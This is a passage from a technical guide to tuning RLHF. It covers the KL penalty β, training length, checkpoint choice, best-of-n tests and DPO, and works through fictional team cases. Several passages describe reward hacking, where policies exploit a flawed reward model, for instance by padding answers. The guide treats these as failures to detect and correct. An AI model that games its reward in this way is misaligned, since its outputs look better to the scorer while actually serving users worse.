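| KL settled near zero, best-of-n wins | Divide β by 3 to 5 | Divide it again |
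| KL still rising at the end, win rate not falling | Train longer | Raise the learning rate |
| Win rate peaked and then fell | Use the earlier checkpoint | Stop sooner or raise β, then improve the reward model |
| Best-of-n fails | Leave the RL settings alone and improve the reward model | Keep the supervised model |
| Score far above that of the best-of-16 responses, win rate flat | Find out what the policy is exploiting and correct the reward | Collect comparisons of the policy's own responses |

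**Lowering β.** In the Gaussian model, cutting β by 20% would raise a KL of 0.02 nats to only 0.03, too small a change for a useful test. Dividing β by 4 raises it to 0.32 nats. With a reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly, the expected win rate then rises from 53% to 63%, and about 120 prompts are enough to detect that improvement. Dividing β by 4 again would bring the KL to about 5 nats.

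**Training longer.** At a constant learning rate and with little penalty, doubling the number of steps should take a policy from 0.5 nats to about 2. Extending the run tests the diagnosis without changing how the policy learns, whereas raising the learning rate can also make the updates noisier. But if the policy is at only 0.02 nats, reaching 2 nats takes ten times as many steps, and tripling the learning rate is a better first change than a run that long.

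Going back to an earlier checkpoint requires no new training. For the next run, stopping sooner and raising the KL penalty coefficient β should have similar effects, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected quality much as early stopping did. Neither is likely to raise peak quality. If the best checkpoint isn't good enough, the team needs a better reward model.

When best-of-n fails, the reward model usually can't pick out the better responses. Lowering β or training longer would then optimize the policy further for a reward that has little to do with quality. Before retraining the reward model, the team should check that the samples included better responses.

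When the reward score rises but the evaluation score doesn't, Verma's troubleshooting guide starts with the reward components and the model's behaviour. This approach suits RLHF too, because changing the optimiser might slow reward hacking but won't stop the reward model from overrating the same responses.

### Two cases with the same training log

The three cases in this section are fictional. Their predictions come from the Gaussian model, so real gains will probably be smaller.

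Two teams have almost identical logs after 2,000 steps. Both have already checked their code.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spread of scores within a prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL divergence, flat since step 300 | 0.03 nats | 0.03 nats |
| Rise in raw score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average length, supervised model → policy | 212 → 214 tokens | 212 → 215 tokens |
| Policy's win rate, 1,000 prompts | 51 ± 3.1% | 50 ± 3.1% |
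| Best-of-16 win rate, 1,000 prompts | 72 ± 2.8% | 52 ± 3.1% |
| Length of the best-of-16 responses | 4% above average | 30% above average |

**Team A's** penalty is too large. The KL settled early, and the penalty of about 0.025 is half the rise in score, as the Gaussian model predicts for a converged policy. The reward model works reasonably well, since a best-of-16 win rate of 72% corresponds to ranking about 65% of pairs correctly.

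The team lowers β to 0.2 and changes nothing else. The KL should settle near 0.5 nats, the score should rise by about 0.2, and the win rate should be about 62%. A win rate of 58% would still confirm the diagnosis, and the team could lower β again.

If the KL stays at 0.03 nats, the penalty wasn't holding the policy back. The team should check whether the code uses the new β and whether the updates are too small. If the KL reaches 0.5 nats and the win rate stays at 50%, the reward model is picking good responses from the supervised model, but the policy isn't learning to write them. Reading the responses whose scores rose most may show what the policy learned instead.

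**Team B** has two faults. Its penalty is as tight as Team A's, and its reward model mostly picks longer answers. To check that better responses were available, the team has a strong language model choose from the same 16 samples. A different judge prefers that model's choices to a single sample 74% of the time, so the reward model is missing good responses.

If Team B copied Team A's change, the KL would rise to 0.5 nats and the score would rise by 0.2, which would make the log look healthier, but the win rate would stay near 51%. At a β of 0.05, the policy could reach a KL of 8 nats, and by then it might be padding most of its answers. The tight penalty has so far limited the harm from the weak reward model.

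So Team B should fix the reward model first. Suppose it collects comparisons of the supervised model's responses, including pairs of short and long answers, and retrains the reward model on them. Best-of-16 now wins 70% of the time, and the spread of scores is 0.6. With β still at 0.8, the optimum would move from 0.03 to 0.28 nats because the scores are further apart. To aim for 2 nats, the team sets β to 0.6/√(2 × 2) = 0.3, which gives a predicted win rate of about 72%.

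The new run changes both the reward model and β, which is acceptable here because best-of-16 has already tested the new reward model without RL. A KL near 2 nats, a win rate clearly above 50% and little change in length would confirm that both faults are gone. If the policy still wins only half its comparisons, the team should look for a training fault or reward hacking, starting with the checkpoints with a KL below 2 nats.

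### A case with a good checkpoint in the middle

**Team C** trained for 1,500 steps with β at 0.02 and a spread of 0.5. It judged only the final model, found no gain and planned to collect more preference data. Judging the saved checkpoints on 800 prompts gives a different result.

| Step | KL divergence | Rise in raw score | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 nat | 0.4 | 204 tokens | 57 ± 3.4% |
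| 500 | 4 nats | 0.8 | 218 tokens | 63 ± 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 16 nats | 1.5 | 265 tokens | 58 ± 3.4% |
| 1,500 | 36 nats | 2.1 | 330 tokens | 51 ± 3.5% |

With these settings, the optimum is about 310 nats from the supervised model, so the penalty hardly limited the policy. Quality peaked around step 500, and the later steps mostly made the answers longer.

The team should first switch to the checkpoint from step 500, then confirm the gain on new prompts and compare steps 500 and 1,500 directly. If step 500 wins clearly, the policy got worse after that step. If the two are about even, the judge may be inconsistent, since a 12-point difference is too large to be chance.

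For the next run, stopping at step 500 would save two thirds of the training time. Raising β makes more sense if different seeds move at different speeds, because the KL at step 500 might then be 4 nats in one run and 10 in another. A β of 0.5/√(2 × 4), or about 0.18, should make the runs settle at similar KLs. If the penalty acts only like early stopping, the peak will again be about 63%. A peak of 70% that repeats with another seed would suggest that the penalty also improved what the policy learned.

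### A small sweep of β

When the team doesn't know how far the policy should move, it can train with three widely spaced values of β. If the spread of scores is 0.2 and 2 nats seems a sensible distance, the formula gives a β of 0.1, and the team can also try 0.025 and 0.4.

| β | Predicted KL divergence at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.125 nats |
| 0.1 | 2 nats |
| 0.025 | 32 nats |

Values of β that are closer together often give results that can't be told apart. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B agents to play Crafter, a survival game, with five values of β from 0.05 to 0.3. Results were very similar between 0.1 and 0.2, with 0.1 slightly ahead. At 0.05, the agent tended to plan only once, at the start of the game, and at 0.3 it kept attempting many invalid actions. The reward came from the game, so these values don't carry over to RLHF.

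The sweep then goes as follows:

1. Use the same supervised model, reward model, prompts, learning rate, batch size and number of steps for every run.
2. Save checkpoints often, and keep those nearest to 0.1, 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 nats. The three runs should yield about nine between them.
3. Compare each checkpoint with the supervised model on the same 500 prompts. In both orders, this takes 9,000 judgements.
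4. Plot win rate against KL, with one line per run.
5. Retest the best checkpoint on new prompts, and repeat its run with another seed.

Comparing only the final models can make a larger β look better than it is. Suppose the run with β at 0.1 ends at 2 nats with a 65% win rate, and the run with β at 0.025 ends at 32 nats with 54%. If the second run also had a 65% win rate when it passed 2 nats, the two values of β did equally well at that distance, and the second run went on too long.

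If all three lines overlap, β affects the win rate mainly by changing how far the policy moves, and the team can choose a checkpoint without more tuning of β. If a run with a larger β has a higher win rate at the same KL, the penalty is doing more than limiting how far the policy moves. With 500 prompts per checkpoint, the margin on the difference between two win rates is up to 6.2 points, so comparing the two checkpoints directly is better. If every line stays flat at 50%, no value of β is likely to help.

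This comparison works only within one algorithm, because some methods need much more KL than others for the same gain.

The advice to use the same number of steps comes from *Lecture 11 Cheat Sheet*, a course summary on tuning deep learning models. It recommends choosing the best checkpoint from each run and using its position to decide how long the next runs should be. If the best checkpoint is always the last, the next runs should be longer. The cheat sheet also warns that run length interacts with learning-rate decay. At step 500 of a 2,000-step run, the learning rate is still high, so a new run that decays it to zero by step 500 won't reproduce that checkpoint.

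### Why β and the learning rate should not change together

A lower β and a higher learning rate can both raise the KL. Suppose a team divides β by 4, triples the learning rate, and sees the KL go from 0.1 to 3 nats while the win rate falls from 51% to 46%. The policy may have moved far enough to exploit the reward model, or the larger steps may have made the updates too noisy. The team can't tell from this one run which happened, so it doesn't know whether it needs a better reward model or a lower learning rate.

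If the win rate rises instead, the team has a better model but doesn't know which change to keep. The original learning rate might have been fine, in which case tripling it only made the next run less stable.

However, there is a good argument against always holding the learning rate fixed. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* distinguishes the setting under study from "nuisance" settings, which must be retuned for each value of the studied setting to make the comparison fair. It usually counts the learning rate as a nuisance setting. If the team holds a setting fixed instead, its conclusions may not apply at other values of that setting. For example, a β of 0.025 might look bad at one learning rate and work well at a lower one.

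The most complete way to tune these settings is to test every value of the KL coefficient β with every learning rate. Spangher and colleagues did this with three values of each and three values of a third setting, for a total of 27 combinations per algorithm and task. For PPO with a learned reward model, the best KL coefficient was 0.1 on both tasks, though the best learning rate differed.

Few teams can do 27 runs to repair one policy. A smaller plan is to try three values of β at one learning rate, then repeat the best run at a third of that rate and at three times it, for five runs in all. If the new runs fall on the same curve of win rate against KL, the learning rate affected only how quickly the policy moved. If one of them does much worse at the same KL, its updates were probably too noisy.

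### What practitioners tune first

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts five to seven main settings for supervised fine-tuning and often more than 12 for RLHF with PPO. Twelve settings make 66 pairs that could interact, so practitioners understandably disagree about where to start.

Some people change the learning rate first. AWS names six settings that explain nearly all flat or collapsing runs in its training service, and lists the learning rate first. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, varied six settings one at a time while training a 0.5B Qwen model on school mathematics with GRPO. The learning rate had the largest effect, and 10⁻⁶ gave the best results. The KL coefficient made no clear difference.

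We can learn little about β in RLHF from that experiment. Its search covered a 200-fold range of learning rates but only a 10-fold range of KL coefficients, from 0.0005 to 0.005. Even at 0.005, the penalty for a policy 10 nats from the reference model is just 0.05, while GRPO's scaled rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. The penalty was probably too weak to matter in any of the runs. The rewards also came from checking answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

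Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402* puts more weight on the KL penalty, which it presents as a guard against reward hacking. It treats the penalty, the number of responses per prompt and advantage normalisation as the most important settings beyond the learning rate.

Studies also disagree on the best learning rate. Brown and colleagues found that 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, then the default in TRL, worked well for PPO on both summaries and dialogue. This is 140 times the rate that Spangher and colleagues most often found best. Brown and colleagues compared rewards on held-out prompts, and the two studies used different models and code, so neither rate is a safe default for another team.

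Much of the disagreement arises because a sweep shows which setting matters most over the range tested, while a team with a failed run needs to know which setting caused that failure. If the KL settled near zero while the learning rate was still high, β is the better setting to change first, even if the learning rate matters more on average. Without a log that points to a cause, starting with the learning rate is reasonable.

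Chen and colleagues also speed up tuning by searching with a small model from the same family. For a 7B Qwen model, this cut the average trial from 8.8 hours with random search to about 0.6 hours. When they trained both sizes with the same five sets of settings, the rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. Five is a small sample, though, and learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ sometimes worked on the small model but caused overfitting in the large one. In RLHF, the team would also have to remeasure the spread of scores for the large model before reusing β.

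Their code saves more time by stopping a trial early if, for five steps in a row, the KL grows by more than 15% per step, the reward falls by more than 10% per step, or the reward stays at zero. The KL rule can stop a healthy run near its start, because if KL grows with the square of the number of steps, it rises by more than 15% per step until about step 14. None of these rules is likely to catch reward hacking, because the reward keeps rising and the KL may grow slowly.

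### When to stop tuning

It helps to set a limit before starting, such as one sweep of β and one new reward model, because there is always another setting to try.

**Keeping the supervised model** is the right choice if a strong judge can't find a better response among 16 samples. RL then has little to make more frequent, and improving the demonstrations would probably help more. Keeping the supervised model is also right if the reward model still fails the best-of-n test after retraining and the team can't afford more comparisons.

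**Best-of-n sampling** makes sense if the reward model passes the test but no policy in the sweep beats the supervised model. The team already knows the win rate, and the supervised model's weights don't change. Every answer requires generating $n$ responses, but in the Gaussian model, best-of-4 provides over half the gain of best-of-16 for a quarter of the computation.

Fine-tuning the supervised model on its own best-of-n responses avoids the extra computation for each answer. Spangher and colleagues tried this with two, four and eight samples, and two or four worked best. On summaries, the resulting models beat the supervised model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO. On dialogue, the rates were 58% and 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

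**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** is worth trying if the preference data are good but PPO keeps failing. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare dialogue responses from both methods with those from the supervised model.

| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| PPO | 58% | 29% | 13% |

In a direct comparison, PPO's responses won 42% of the time and DPO's won 30%. DPO, a much simpler method, therefore achieved most of the gain on this task. Spangher and colleagues measured a 69% win rate for DPO on both of their tasks, but their version collected new preferences during training.

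DPO can fail badly when the preference pairs don't resemble what the model writes. Xu and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it on preference data about safety. After DPO, 55.4% of its responses were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the same dataset before DPO raised that 55.4% to 71.8%. On competitive programming, the DPO model solved no problems and wrote meaningless code. A team should therefore fine-tune on the preferred responses before trying DPO, or collect pairs from its own supervised model.

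Switching to DPO won't fix misleading labels either. Xu and colleagues prove that if PPO can find a policy by exploiting a reward model trained on a set of comparisons, that policy also minimises the DPO loss on those comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a length correction to DPO's objective didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. If Team B's labels favour long answers, a DPO model will probably learn to write long answers too.
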